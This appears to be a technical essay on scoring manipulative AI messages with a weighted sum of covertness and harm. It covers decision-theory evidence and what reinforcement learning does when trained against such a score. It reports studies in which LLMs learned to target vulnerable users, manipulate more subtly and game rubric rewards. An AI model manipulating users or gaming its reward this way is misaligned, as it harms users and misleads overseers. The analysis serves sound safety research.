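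The ellipses suggest that adding covertness and harm could work well even if the two interact. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its three properties in pairs and adding the three products. This rule consisted entirely of interactions, yet an equally weighted sum of the properties correlated with it at 0.97. If messages were spread evenly over both scales and the two ratings were unrelated, the sum of covertness and harm would correlate at about 0.93 with their product. An evaluator who believes the product is the right measure would therefore lose fairly little, on average, by adding instead.

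Dawes requires the variables to be standardized first, so that they have the same spread, and says that equal weights would otherwise be "nonsensical". M's ratings all run from 0 to 1, but that doesn't give them equal spread. Dawes's results also assume that a higher rating always counts in the same direction, whatever the other ratings are. A surprise party violates this assumption if secrecy makes it better.

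### Other methods often give the same ranking

A weighted sum might beat intuition but still do worse than a more complex formula. In *A comparison of multiple criteria analysis techniques for water resource management*, Hajkowicz and Higgins (2008) tested this on six published decisions, including one about irrigation systems in Thailand and one about projects on the Danube. They ranked the same options with a weighted sum and four other methods, keeping the ratings and weights the same.

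Hajkowicz and Higgins measured agreement on a scale where 1 means all five methods gave the same ranking. Three decisions scored 1.00, and the others scored 0.98, 0.91 and 0.81. All five methods chose the same best option in every decision. They conclude that analysts should worry less about the method and more about which criteria and options to include.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because some of the methods are closely related to a weighted sum. PROMETHEE II compares the options in pairs and gives the better one credit on each criterion. In the version that Hajkowicz and Higgins used, the credit is the size of its lead multiplied by the criterion's weight. The net credit between two options therefore equals the difference between their weighted sums, so the two methods always produce the same ranking. Another method averages the highest and lowest weighted sums that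 an option could get if the analyst knew only the order of the weights. None of the five methods gives any criterion a veto.

In the Thai decision, four of the ten options also made agreement easy. Each was worse than another option on at least one criterion and better on none, so any sensible method would rank it below that option.

The methods disagreed most about which water projects to choose for an Iranian city, where the rankings from two methods correlated at only 0.29. Some of the ratings there gave only an order, such as better or worse, and one method treated these differently from measured quantities. Such ratings could be a problem for M too, because a covertness rating of 0.6 may mean little more than "more hidden than 0.5".

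### Which mistakes do the most damage

Stewart (1996) used simulations to test how well weighted sums work when they are built with mistakes. He gave simulated decision makers a true set of preferences, then modelled those preferences with a sum while leaving out criteria, mixing criteria together or adding inconsistent answers. No option was worse than another on every criterion, so every comparison required a trade-off. The sum still recovered the true order well if the mistakes were moderate and the model allowed the value of each extra unit of a criterion to change.

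That last condition excludes M, which uses a single straight line for each criterion. Durbach (2003) reports in *The treatment of uncertainty in multicriteria decision making*, a thesis that Stewart supervised, that Stewart got extremely poor results with such lines. Stewart's favourable result therefore applies to a sum whose scales someone has already curved to fit the committee's views. He also assumed that the true preferences were additive for the right set of criteria, so his simulations can't settle whether covertness and harm should be added.

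Durbach's own simulations are a harder test, because the true preferences followed a multiplicative formula and the outcomes were uncertain. In his last experiment, the additive ranking placed the truly best option first or second 92% of the time under the best conditions, and 34% of the time when every kind of mistake was at its worst.

Leaving out criteria reduced accuracy the most. Omitting one of the seven cut the chance that the truly best option ranked in the top three from 85% to 65%, and omitting two cut it to 52%. Mixing criteria enough to badly violate independence had a smaller effect. When the weights, which averaged 0.14, were off by around 0.05, the best option still ranked in the top two more than 75% of the time.

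People often judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and a question can shift that point. Stewart thought these shifts might be one of the most sensitive areas, but they did the least harm of the four mistakes in Durbach's last experiment.

On this evidence, an evaluator who has spent weeks adjusting M's weights might have done better to ask whether four dimensions are enough.

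### A sum is easy to inspect and dispute

When M passes message A, anyone can see from the four contributions to the total that A passed because of its openness. A customer who thinks harm should count for more can give it more weight and recalculate the total. Hajkowicz and Higgins note that a weighted sum fits in a simple spreadsheet, and that decision makers are unlikely to use a method they can't understand.

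Separating the ratings from the weights can also help people who disagree. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted a new type of bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Policymakers told two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, that they cared about stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones and found a bullet that everyone accepted.

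The weights may have had little to do with this success, because the chosen bullet was better than the old one on all three dimensions and any positive weights would have favoured the change. Equal weights were also less neutral than they sounded. The ratings for serious injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so two thirds of the weight went to nearly the same thing. But a critic could notice this from the published ratings, which would be much harder with an expert's overall verdict.

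Another merit is that small rating errors have small effects on the total. If someone rates harm 0.1 too high, M rises by 0.03, whatever the other ratings are. The verdict is less stable, because a small error can turn a narrow pass like message A's into a fail. Reporting the total alongside the verdict shows which cases were close.

### From surveying transcripts to training a model

Researchers who study weighted sums assume that scoring the options doesn't change them. For example, how Dawes weighted a student's test scores didn't affect her grades. Another of his examples shows how the assumption can fail. He predicted couples' happiness by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. The result correlated with happiness at 0.40 in an Oregon study and 0.81 in a Texan one. Dawes suspected that the Texan figure was higher because those couples rated their happiness after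 keeping count. One participant decided to divorce after seeing the tally. Harford (2026), who retells the story in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, advises asking about happiness first.

An evaluator who surveys a fixed set of chat transcripts is safe from this problem, because the assistant has already written its messages.

She should check whether the ratings rise and fall together rather than assume it. The argument that weights hardly matter weakens as the correlation between the ratings falls below zero. At −0.8, X + 2Y and 2X + Y are uncorrelated. Covertness and harm correlate at about −0.94 across the four savings messages, which is why the choice of weights changed so many verdicts. In *CogManip*, the plain total correlates strongly with users' resistance, which suggests that a sum may work much better on real transcripts.

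Selection can create a negative correlation where none existed. Dawes mentions this problem in studies of admitted students. Someone with poor test scores probably got in because the rest of her application was strong, so the measures tend to be negatively correlated among those admitted. Filtering messages by M would have the same effect. If covertness and harm were unrelated and evenly spread, they would correlate at −0.5 among the messages that passed, and the correlation between their sum and their product would fall from 0.93 to 0.73. The evaluator should therefore survey transcripts from before any such filtering.

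Success in these studies also means being right on average. Remus and Jenicke objected in 1978 that a correlation ignores how much harm different mistakes do. Dawes replied that most social decisions involve choosing the best of several options, for which a good ranking is enough, and that the critics hadn't shown that human judges would look better if mistakes were weighted by their harm. This reply is fair for a survey that ranks models by their average manipulation, but it doesn't help a bank that must pass or stop each message. If one message in a thousand is a ruinous push like A, M can pass all of these and still be 99.9% accurate by classifying every other message correctly.

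All three assumptions become doubtful once a developer subtracts M from a training reward. The messages no longer stay fixed, because the penalty is meant to change them. Training can also favour messages that are low on one dimension and high on another, much as a filter does. Messages that M scores wrongly may have been rare in the survey, but they can become the assistant's normal output if they earn more reward, so M's average accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards.

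## What happens when a system is trained against the score

Reinforcement learning changes a system's behaviour to improve a score. If a developer uses M to decide how much reward a message earns, training will favour whatever change improves M with the least loss of other reward. That change may not make the message much less bad.

### Which way the penalty pushes

Training moves in small steps, and the gradient gives the direction of each step. The gradient of a penalty is a list of slopes, one for each dimension. Each slope is the rate at which the penalty rises as that dimension rises. A small step of a given size lowers the penalty most when it reduces each dimension in proportion to its slope.

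M is a weighted sum with the same weights for every message, so a given increase in openness improves the score by the same amount whether the message is harmless or gravely harmful.

With other formulas, the direction in which training pushes the system depends on a message's current ratings. If the penalty were covertness × harm, the slope for covertness would equal the harm rating. Making a message more open would then reduce the penalty a lot if the message were very harmful, but not at all if it were harmless.

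### A sales message

Suppose an assistant earns reward by selling financial products. Its usual message has covertness of 0.6 and harm of 0.8, with incentive and intent at 0.5 as before, so M is 0.62, which is high enough for the message to be flagged. Both covertness and harm help sales. Reducing covertness by a full unit would lower the reward by 1 unit, while reducing harm by a full unit would lower it by 5, perhaps because the harm comes from the fees that make the product profitable. Assume for now that raising either above these levels wouldn't increase sales.

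Suppose first that a flagged message gets no reward, so the assistant has to bring the sum of covertness and harm below the verdict threshold of 1. That requires cutting just over 0.4 from the two combined. Lowering covertness to just under 0.2 reduces reward by about 0.4 units, while lowering harm to just under 0.4 reduces it by about 2. Training will therefore favour openness, and customers will get a franker message about a product that is just as bad for them.

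Suppose the developer subtracts 10 × M from the reward instead. Cutting either dimension by one unit then reduces the penalty by 10 × 0.3 = 3. A unit of covertness adds only 1 to the original reward, so covertness falls to 0, but a unit of harm adds 5, so harm stays where it was.

If the costs were the other way round, so would the results be.

| Cost of giving up one unit | Result if the message must pass | Result with a penalty of 10 × M |
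|---|---|---|
| Covertness 1, harm 5 | Covertness just under 0.2, harm 0.8 | Covertness 0, harm 0.8 |
| Covertness 5, harm 1 | Covertness 0.6, harm just under 0.4 | Covertness 0.6, harm 0 |

The weights are equal in both rows. Whether customers end up with an honest bad deal or a sneaky harmless one depends on whether sneakiness or harm is easier for the assistant to give up. A committee that chose the weights by comparing messages never considered that.

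Harm could even rise. Suppose the company introduces a worse product, and harm above 0.8 also adds 5 per unit to the reward. The assistant could make its message completely open, raise harm to just under 1 and still pass. Its reward would be about 0.4 higher than at the start, because the extra harm adds about 1.0 and the lost concealment subtracts 0.6.

### Weight divided by cost

An assistant that has to pass the threshold first lowers the dimension with the highest ratio of weight to the effort needed to lower it. It moves on to the next dimension only if the first reaches 0 and the message still fails. In the first row of the table, this ratio is 0.3 for covertness and 0.06 for harm, so the assistant lowers covertness first.

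With a penalty of k × M, training reduces every dimension for which k × weight is greater than the reward lost per unit of reduction. Covertness starts to fall when k passes 3.3, and harm when k passes 16.7. A developer who noticed that harm hadn't fallen could raise the penalty to 20 × M and eliminate both. But she would need to know roughly how much reward the assistant gains from harm, and a penalty that large might also teach it to stop discussing financial products at all.

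Better weights help less than one might hope, because they reflect how bad the committee thinks each dimension is but not how much the assistant gains from it. The committee's swap gave covertness a weight of 0.15 and harm 0.45. The ratios of weight to reward are then 0.15 for covertness and 0.09 for harm, so the assistant still reduces covertness first. To pass the threshold, it would give up all its concealment and then cut harm from 0.8 to just under 0.67. With a penalty of 10 times the new score, removing a unit of harm would reduce the penalty by 4.5 but lose 5 in reward, so harm doesn't fall at all.

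The interaction term, which makes covertness count for more when harm is high, doesn't fix this example either. With a penalty of 10 times that score, removing all the covertness lowers the penalty by 0.86 and the reward by 0.6, for a net gain of 0.26. Removing all the harm instead gives a net gain of 0.22, and removing both gives a net loss of 0.38. The assistant therefore does best by becoming open and staying harmful. Once it is open, removing a unit of harm lowers the penalty by only 4.2 instead of about 5.3, so the assistant has less incentive to reduce harm than before.

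The reward measures sales, and much of what the company gains from a high fee is what the customer loses. If the reward instead measured benefits to everyone, and 10 × M correctly measured the damage in the same units, an economist might defend this result. Cutting a unit of harm would then prevent 3 units of damage but sacrifice 5 units of benefit, so society would be better off with the harm. The case for taxing pollution instead of banning it works the same way.

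So far, each unit cut from a dimension has lost the same amount of sales as the last, which is why one dimension collapses while the other doesn't move. More realistically, the first few disclosures lose hardly any sales and the last few lose many. Suppose the sales lost per further unit are 10 times the amount already cut for covertness, and 50 times for harm. With a penalty of 10 × M, each dimension falls until the next small cut loses as much in sales as it saves in penalty, which is 3 per unit. Covertness then falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and harm from 0.8 to 0.74. If the message only has to pass the threshold, they fall to about 0.27 and 0.73. Both dimensions now fall, but covertness falls five times as far as harm.

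### Thresholds that turn into penalties

A developer may avoid a pure pass-or-fail reward for a practical reason. If every message the assistant tries is flagged, they all earn the same reward, and training has no basis for favoring one over another. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) makes this point about rewards that require a response to pass every check. A sum gives credit for partial improvement, but the developer must specify how gains on one check offset losses on another.

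She could instead set the training algorithm to maximize sales while keeping M below 0.5. In practice, this limit usually becomes a penalty again. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this kind of algorithm optimizes a weighted sum and adjusts the weights during training. The algorithm raises the penalty while the system breaks the limit and lowers it afterwards.

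For the sales message with constant costs, the penalty would rise to about 3.3 × M. Covertness would then fall, the message would pass, and the penalty would stop rising, far below the 16.7 × M needed to reduce harm.

### Paying people for several tasks

Employers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker who divides her effort among several tasks and is paid for measured performance. When the measures track effort directly, she works on each task until the pay for a little more effort only just makes up for the effort. The same rule produced the mixture above, with k × weight in place of the pay rate.

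Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills, but they don't measure curiosity or creative thinking. If the two kinds of teaching compete for a teacher's time, paying for the first reduces the second. When the test measures basic skills without error, the best pay rate is

benefit of basic skills − displacement × benefit of higher-order skills,

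where displacement is how much higher-order teaching the teacher gives up for each extra unit of basic teaching. If a unit of basic skills is worth 1, a unit of higher-order skills is worth 2 and displacement is 0.5, the best pay rate is zero. The test may be perfectly accurate and the school should still ignore it when setting pay.

A similar result holds for a builder who remodels a house. The owner can easily tell whether the work finished on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without courtesy and attention to detail, a fixed fee is best. This assumes that builders enjoy the work up to a point and will do some of it well without a bonus, which may not be true of all of them. A model in training has no equivalent motivation unless earlier training has given it good habits.

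The analogy works for M if openness is easier to rate than harm. A judge can often tell from the text whether an assistant has disclosed its aims, but a bad fund may take years to ruin an investor. Rewarding openness would then be risky if it displaced efforts to reduce harm. For instance, an assistant that could no longer hide its pressure might make up for the lost sales by pushing products with higher fees. If the two don't compete, as in the simple version of the sales example, the reward for openness doesn't cause the harm that remains, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument gives no reason to reward openness less.

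They also point out that an employer can encourage a task by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. The developer could do the same by halving the reward for sales. The system would then lose 2.5 in reward for each unit of harm it gave up and 0.5 for each unit of covertness. Both losses are smaller than the 3 in penalty it would avoid per unit, so a penalty of 10 × M would now be enough to remove both harm and covertness. This is arithmetically the same as doubling the penalty, but it draws attention to the commission, where the problem started.

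### When a weighted sum is enough

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give the best theoretical argument for keeping a weighted sum. They model someone who has a fixed amount of effort and wants a high score. The evaluator can't see how she uses that effort, only its effects on a set of measured features.

Suppose a student's grade depends on a test and homework. She can study, which improves both marks, cheat on the test, or copy her homework. A unit of effort spent studying adds 2 points to each mark, while cheating adds 3 points to the test and copying adds 3 to the homework. Cheating and copying each raise a single mark faster than studying does, but the teacher can still get her to study by choosing the right weights. If each mark counts for half the grade, a unit of effort adds 2 points to the grade when she studies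 and only 1.5 when she cheats or copies. In this example, studying adds the most as long as the test has between one third and two thirds of the weight. If the test counted for 80%, cheating would add 2.4 points to the grade, so she would cheat.

If cheating and copying added 5 points instead of 3, no weights would get the student to study. The student could replace each unit of study with 0.4 units of cheating and 0.4 units of copying, get the same marks and have 0.2 units of effort left over. A more complicated grading rule wouldn't help either, as long as better marks never lowered the grade. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any such rule can induce a given pattern of effort, some weighted sum can too.

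This is consistent with the earlier finding that some options can't rank first under any weighted sum. In the paper's model, effort can be divided in any proportion and brings diminishing returns, so the frontier never curves inward. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds suitable weights whenever any exist, but the evaluator must know how effort turns into ratings to use it.

For an assistant, the equivalent of studying would be a change that reduces covertness and harm together. Suppose that, for the same loss of sales, it could cut covertness by 0.3 with a disclosure, cut harm by 0.3 with a cheaper product, or cut both by 0.2 by asking what the customer needs and openly recommending something suitable. Either of the first two changes would lower M by 0.09 and the third would lower it by 0.12, so training would favour the honest recommendation. The sales message went wrong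 partly because no option like this was available.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's students always want a higher score, whereas an assistant facing a threshold only has to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to people who make just enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability. It also allows a wider range of costs and covers people who don't fully know how the classifier works.

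### What the score leaves out

M at least includes harm, whereas *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens to things that an objective omits. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.

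They prove that if the robot's optimization settles, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little further, use the freed resources to improve something in the objective, and score higher, so its optimization would not have settled.

They illustrate this with a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The designer gives the system only the first two because they are easier to measure. Total value rises at first and then falls below where it started. The same happens with any other pair of attributes. Because of the early improvement, a developer who checked the results after a short training run would wrongly conclude that the objective was working.

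Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, an attribute missing from the score must be able to fall far enough, and gains in other attributes must not be able to keep making up for it. The damage may be unlimited even when the ratings are confined to a range from 0 to 1.

M doesn't count harm to anyone except the user, or damage to her reasoning that the assistant inflicts openly. A guilt trip that she can see through and costs her no money would score close to zero on both covertness and harm. If open pressure sells products, training against M could lead the assistant to nag users instead of concealing things from them.

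M includes harm, but in the sales example the weight on harm was too small to affect the result. A weight has no effect when improving on that dimension adds less to the score than it loses elsewhere.

### Training with a judge of harmful replies

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models in conditions where manipulation was rewarded. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and rewarded it for positive feedback from simulated users. The conversations covered therapy, booking tickets, advice about risky choices, and politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to target vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of users, while behaving appropriately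 with the rest.

The researchers then tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even at 75% of the training data, though it made the models look better on safety benchmarks. The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. In one version, the judge rated harm from 1 to 5 and the researchers discarded anything above 2. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every case, and in some cases filtering led the model to learn subtler manipulation.

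These judges rated harm without rating covertness separately, so the experiment doesn't test whether one offsets the other. The users were also simulated, and the model is small and old by current standards. The result is still a warning about M's covertness rating in particular, because if subtle manipulation is harder for a judge to see, the ratings will be least reliable for the messages that are most important to catch.

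Later experiments have trained models on weighted sums of checklist items, such as "recommends the correct dose", but none of the studies described below trained a model against a sum of covertness and harm.

### Checklists as rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used these checklists, or rubrics, to train models to answer medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote 7 to 20 items for each question and labelled them by importance. In the version that used a weighted sum, an essential item had a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall to avoid 0.9. Another model checked whether the answer met each item, and the reward was the weight of the items met divided by the total weight.

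One of their examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Giving a safe dose is one of two essential items. The other items include explaining the calculation and interpreting the test results. With these weights, a response that met every item except the safe dose would score 0.81, while one that met only the items for the safe dose and the right formula would score 0.38. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also uses the term "compensation" for when a response misses a critical item and recovers the lost reward by meeting easier ones.

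The best rubric method still improved scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by doctors, by up to 31% relative to training on a judge's direct rating. That method gave the judge the whole checklist and asked for one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums offer more control but "can be brittle".

The importance labels also made little difference. Models trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, and models trained without the labels scored 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls, the items that described what to avoid, left the score at 37.2%, while keeping only the essential items reduced it to 34.9%. Dawes's flat maximum would predict this if good answers tend to meet most of the items together. The results are less reassuring about harm, since the pitfalls had no visible effect on the overall score.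 Gunjal and colleagues suggest this may be because the model that wrote them was bad at anticipating mistakes.

### Which items rise and which don't

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what models learn from such a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as a cheap judge, and others used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. As a check, three frontier models then graded the same answers.

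Researchers sorted the items in 500 rubrics into two main types. Presence items reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Absence items check that the answer contains no errors or other unwanted content.

| Type of item | Share of total weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

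Scores on presence items rose by almost 15 percentage points, and scores on absence items fell slightly. After weighting, the rise added about 13 points to the total out of 100, and the drop subtracted about 0.2. Meeting every absence item would have added only about 4 points.

The weights alone could explain this pattern, but difficulty probably matters too, since adding a disclaimer is much easier than making sure that every claim in an answer is true. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't vary the weights. They say that their evidence on this point is correlational, and they ran each training configuration only once.

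Other measures suggest that the neglect made the answers worse. In the medical run with the more accurate judge, the three frontier models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers had become longer and contained more false claims.

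With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the model increasingly earned credit for items it hadn't met. All three frontier models rejected 39% of the newly credited items at the start of the medical run and 65% by the end. Using GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, kept that figure between 15% and 21% and roughly halved the decline in overall quality on medical questions. But even an accurate judge can't correct for qualities that the score gives no weight.

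A covertness rating could easily behave like a presence item. If a sentence such as "I may earn a commission on this product" lowers the rating, training will add the sentence, whether or not customers read it or understand how the commission could affect the advice. This would be the easiest form of openness to add, so under the weight-to-cost rule, training would find it before any other.

### Why neglect can feed on itself

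A sum also hides the individual ratings from the training process. A message with covertness of 0.9 and harm of 0.1 gets the same total as one with these ratings swapped, so training pushes equally towards both. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this can get worse during training. A model may learn the right format and length before it learns to answer correctly. Once most of its attempts are well-formatted wrong answers, it produces few correct ones to learn from.

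The reason is that these algorithms can't measure the slope of the reward directly and have to estimate it from sampled responses. A common method, which Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both used, generates several responses to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. *CompoWorld* (2026) shows that with a rubric, this update is a weighted sum of separate signals, one for each item. Each signal comes from the difference between responses that met the item and responses that didn't.

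If all the responses score the same on an item, that item provides no training signal, whatever its weight. Suppose the sales assistant tries 16 messages that vary in covertness but all promote the same high-fee product. Every difference in M then comes from covertness. The developer could multiply the harm weight by 100 without teaching the assistant anything about harm, because it has never tried a less harmful message.

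### Moving the weights during training

Several recent methods shift weight towards whatever the model still gets wrong. *MetaRubric* (2026) explains that under fixed weights, items the model has mastered keep their share of the reward, while those it keeps missing get no extra weight. *Focal Reward* (2026) and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) reduce the weight on whatever is already near its maximum.

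*CompoWorld* gives each item a weight in proportion to λ + (1 − p), where p is the share of responses that meet it and λ is a constant that keeps every weight above zero. With λ at 0.1, two items met by 90% and 20% of responses would get 18% and 82% of the weight. Reweighting improved the evaluation scores in the runs the paper reports. It can't help with an item that no response meets, because that item adds zero to every score whatever its weight.

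The same idea would only partly work on the sales message. Suppose covertness has fallen to 0 and the developer moves its weight to harm, raising harm's weight to 0.6. With a penalty of 10 × M, each unit of harm now adds 6 to the penalty but only 5 to the reward, so harm falls. But covertness now has no weight and concealment still adds 1 per unit to the reward, so the assistant goes back to hiding things. Keeping both down would take a weight above 0.1 on covertness and above 0.5 on harm, which together exceed the 0.6 available. At 12 × M, weights of 0.1 and 0.5 would be enough.

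Changing the weights also changes the exchange rate the committee agreed to. *MetaRubric* similarly limits each adjustment so that training changes the rubric's emphasis without overturning its priorities. For M, the committee's rate was one third, while weights of 0.1 and 0.5 imply one fifth. The developer would have to explain that she chose the new rate because of what concealment and harm earn for the company.

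## Rules that stop one dimension from offsetting another

A message can do more harm without scoring higher if it also becomes more open, however a developer sets M's weights. To prevent this, she has to add another rule or replace the sum. She could take the highest rating, multiply the ratings, or set a veto, which is a limit on one dimension that determines the verdict regardless of the other ratings. Some of these rules allow less offsetting than a sum and others allow more, depending on whether the ratings measure something good or something bad.

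### What "non-compensatory" means

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn defined non-compensatory preferences in 1976. Under his definition, the order of two options depends only on which dimensions favour which option, and never on by how much. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002), in *An introduction to Nontransitive Decomposable Conjoint Measurement with application to Noncompensatory Preferences*, give the formal version. For ratings of badness, let P(x, y) be the set of dimensions on which x is worse than y. An ordering is non-compensatory if

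P(x, y) = P(z, w) and P(y, x) = P(w, z)

together imply that x ranks worse than y exactly when z ranks worse than w.

M fails this test. Message A is more harmful and less covert than message C, and C is more harmful and less covert than message B. M ranks A worse than C because A is more harmful, but it ranks B worse than C because B is more covert. The deciding dimension changes because M depends on the size of the differences.

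If only covertness and harm vary, and both count, just three orderings pass. In the first, harm always takes priority, which ranks the messages A, D, C, B from worst to best. In the second, covertness always takes priority, which ranks them B, D, C, A. In the third, two messages tie whenever the dimensions rank them in opposite orders, so the only firm result is that D is worse than C. Few committees would want any of these. For example, if harm always takes priority, an open message with harm of 0.11 ranks worse than a completely hidden one with harm of 0.10.

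Most practical rules therefore allow partial compensation, in which small differences can offset each other but large ones either can't be offset or require increasingly large gains on other dimensions. Denis Bouyssou's 1986 paper *Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM* proposed four variants of Fishburn's definition that differ in how they treat dimensions on which two options tie. He apparently hoped to build a scale of how much compensation each method allows, though a reviewer thought this was still a long way off.

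Bouyssou and Pirlot later suggested counting how many sizes of difference a method distinguishes on each dimension. A strictly non-compensatory method distinguishes three: better, equal and worse. Vetoes raise the number to at most five in *An axiomatic approach to TACTIC* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2005), because some differences are then large enough to block a conclusion. A weighted sum distinguishes as many sizes as its scales allow.

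The minimum and the maximum don't fit on this scale. Bouyssou and Pirlot consider them intuitively non-compensatory but point out that they violate independence. Under a maximum, raising covertness from 0.1 to 0.5 raises a harmless message's score but doesn't change the score of a message with harm of 0.9. Someone who asks for a "non-compensatory" manipulation score probably wants to be sure that nothing can make up for a ruinous fund, rather than wanting Fishburn's condition.

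### Why the direction of the ratings matters

Most advice about these rules assumes that higher ratings are better. In *Add or multiply?*, Tofallis (2014) recommends multiplying because it can favour all-rounders. In his example, a manager is hiring an assistant based on skill and personality. A candidate who scores 9 on one and 1 on the other gets a product of 9, while a candidate who scores 4 on both gets 16. With an equally weighted sum, the all-rounder would rank lower, with 8 against 10.

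M's ratings measure badness, so multiplying them lets one dimension offset another more than a sum does. A message with zero covertness would score zero however much harm it does. In M's weighted sum, zero covertness removes only covertness's own contribution, which is at most 0.3. Taking the minimum rating would also give such a message a score of zero.

With a maximum, on the other hand, openness can't lower the score of a very harmful message. An evaluator can see the connection by reversing the scales. If openness is 1 − covertness and safety is 1 − harm, then

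minimum of openness and safety = 1 − maximum of covertness and harm.

An evaluator who believes a message is only as good as its worst feature should take the minimum if the ratings measure goodness, or the maximum if they measure badness. A weighted sum ranks messages in the same order from best to worst either way, which may be why people used to sums forget to check what the ratings measure.

The next table applies each rule to covertness and harm, leaving out incentive and intent. The geometric mean of two ratings is the square root of their product. The reversed version subtracts the geometric mean of openness and safety from 1, so a higher score is still worse. The veto stops any message with harm of 0.7 or more.

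| Message | Minimum | Geometric mean | Reversed geometric mean | Maximum | Harm veto at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open push into a ruinous fund | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.90 | stopped |
| B: silent reordering at almost no cost | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.95 | passes |
| C: middling on both | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | passes |
| D: fairly high on both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | passes |

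With a threshold of 0.5, the minimum and the ordinary geometric mean flag only D, while the maximum and the reversed geometric mean flag A, B and D. Both geometric means apply the same formula to the same facts, but the ordinary one ranks A, the push into the ruinous fund, as the least bad message, and the reversed one ranks it as worse than D. A developer who copied a product from a paper about rating good answers and applied it to ratings of badness could easily move A's score further below the threshold.

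### Which rule suits which question

The minimum and the geometric mean suit the question "is it manipulation?" if every dimension they include is necessary for manipulation. Someone who thinks manipulation is hidden influence, harmful or not, should therefore leave harm out. The minimum of incentive, intent and covertness is 0.05 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.45 for C and 0.5 for D, so a threshold of 0.5 flags B and D. This rule is close to the test that Franklin and colleagues propose for regulators.

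Neither rule suits someone who accepts Cohen's cluster view, which gives her a better reason to keep a sum.

If the score is meant to answer "how bad is it?", a veto on harm is the simplest way to stop A from passing. The veto alone would still pass D, which has fairly high ratings on both dimensions, so a bank would probably want the veto as well as a sum. With M's original weights, the sum and the veto together flag A, B and D. With the committee's weights of 0.15 for covertness and 0.45 for harm, adding the veto changes none of the four verdicts.

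The veto is still useful with those weights. A completely open message passes the committee's sum only if its harm is below 0.67, but that assumes incentive and intent stay at 0.5. If both fell to 0, an open message with the maximum harm would total 0.45 and pass if there were no veto.

The maximum is a questionable measure of badness. It ranks B as the worst of the four messages because 0.95 is larger than 0.9. That ranking is right only if near-total secrecy about a harmless list is as serious as a loss near the top of the harm scale. The evaluator could fix this by shrinking the covertness scale, but to do so she would need to compare the two dimensions level by level, much as the Choquet integral requires.

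### What an optimizer does with each rule

The sales message starts with covertness of 0.6 and harm of 0.8. Lowering covertness by one unit reduces the reward by 1, and lowering harm by one unit reduces it by 5. Suppose again that flagged messages earn no reward and that raising either dimension doesn't increase sales. The table shows how the message can pass under each rule with the smallest loss of reward.

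| Rule for passing | Final covertness | Final harm | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| M below 0.5 | just under 0.2 | 0.8 | about 0.4 |
| Minimum below 0.5 | just under 0.5 | 0.8 | about 0.1 |
| Geometric mean below 0.5 | just under 0.31 | 0.8 | about 0.3 |
| Maximum below 0.5 | just under 0.5 | just under 0.5 | about 1.6 |
| Harm below 0.7 | 0.6 | just under 0.7 | about 0.5 |
| Harm below 0.7 and M below 0.5 | about 0.3 | just under 0.7 | about 0.8 |

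The minimum and the geometric mean leave harm at 0.8 and require even less openness than M does. The veto alone lowers harm by a tenth of the scale and changes nothing else. Combining it with M's threshold lowers both dimensions, but the message is more covert than it would be under M alone, at 0.3 instead of 0.2. M's exchange rate still applies below the veto, so the reduction in harm allows more covertness.

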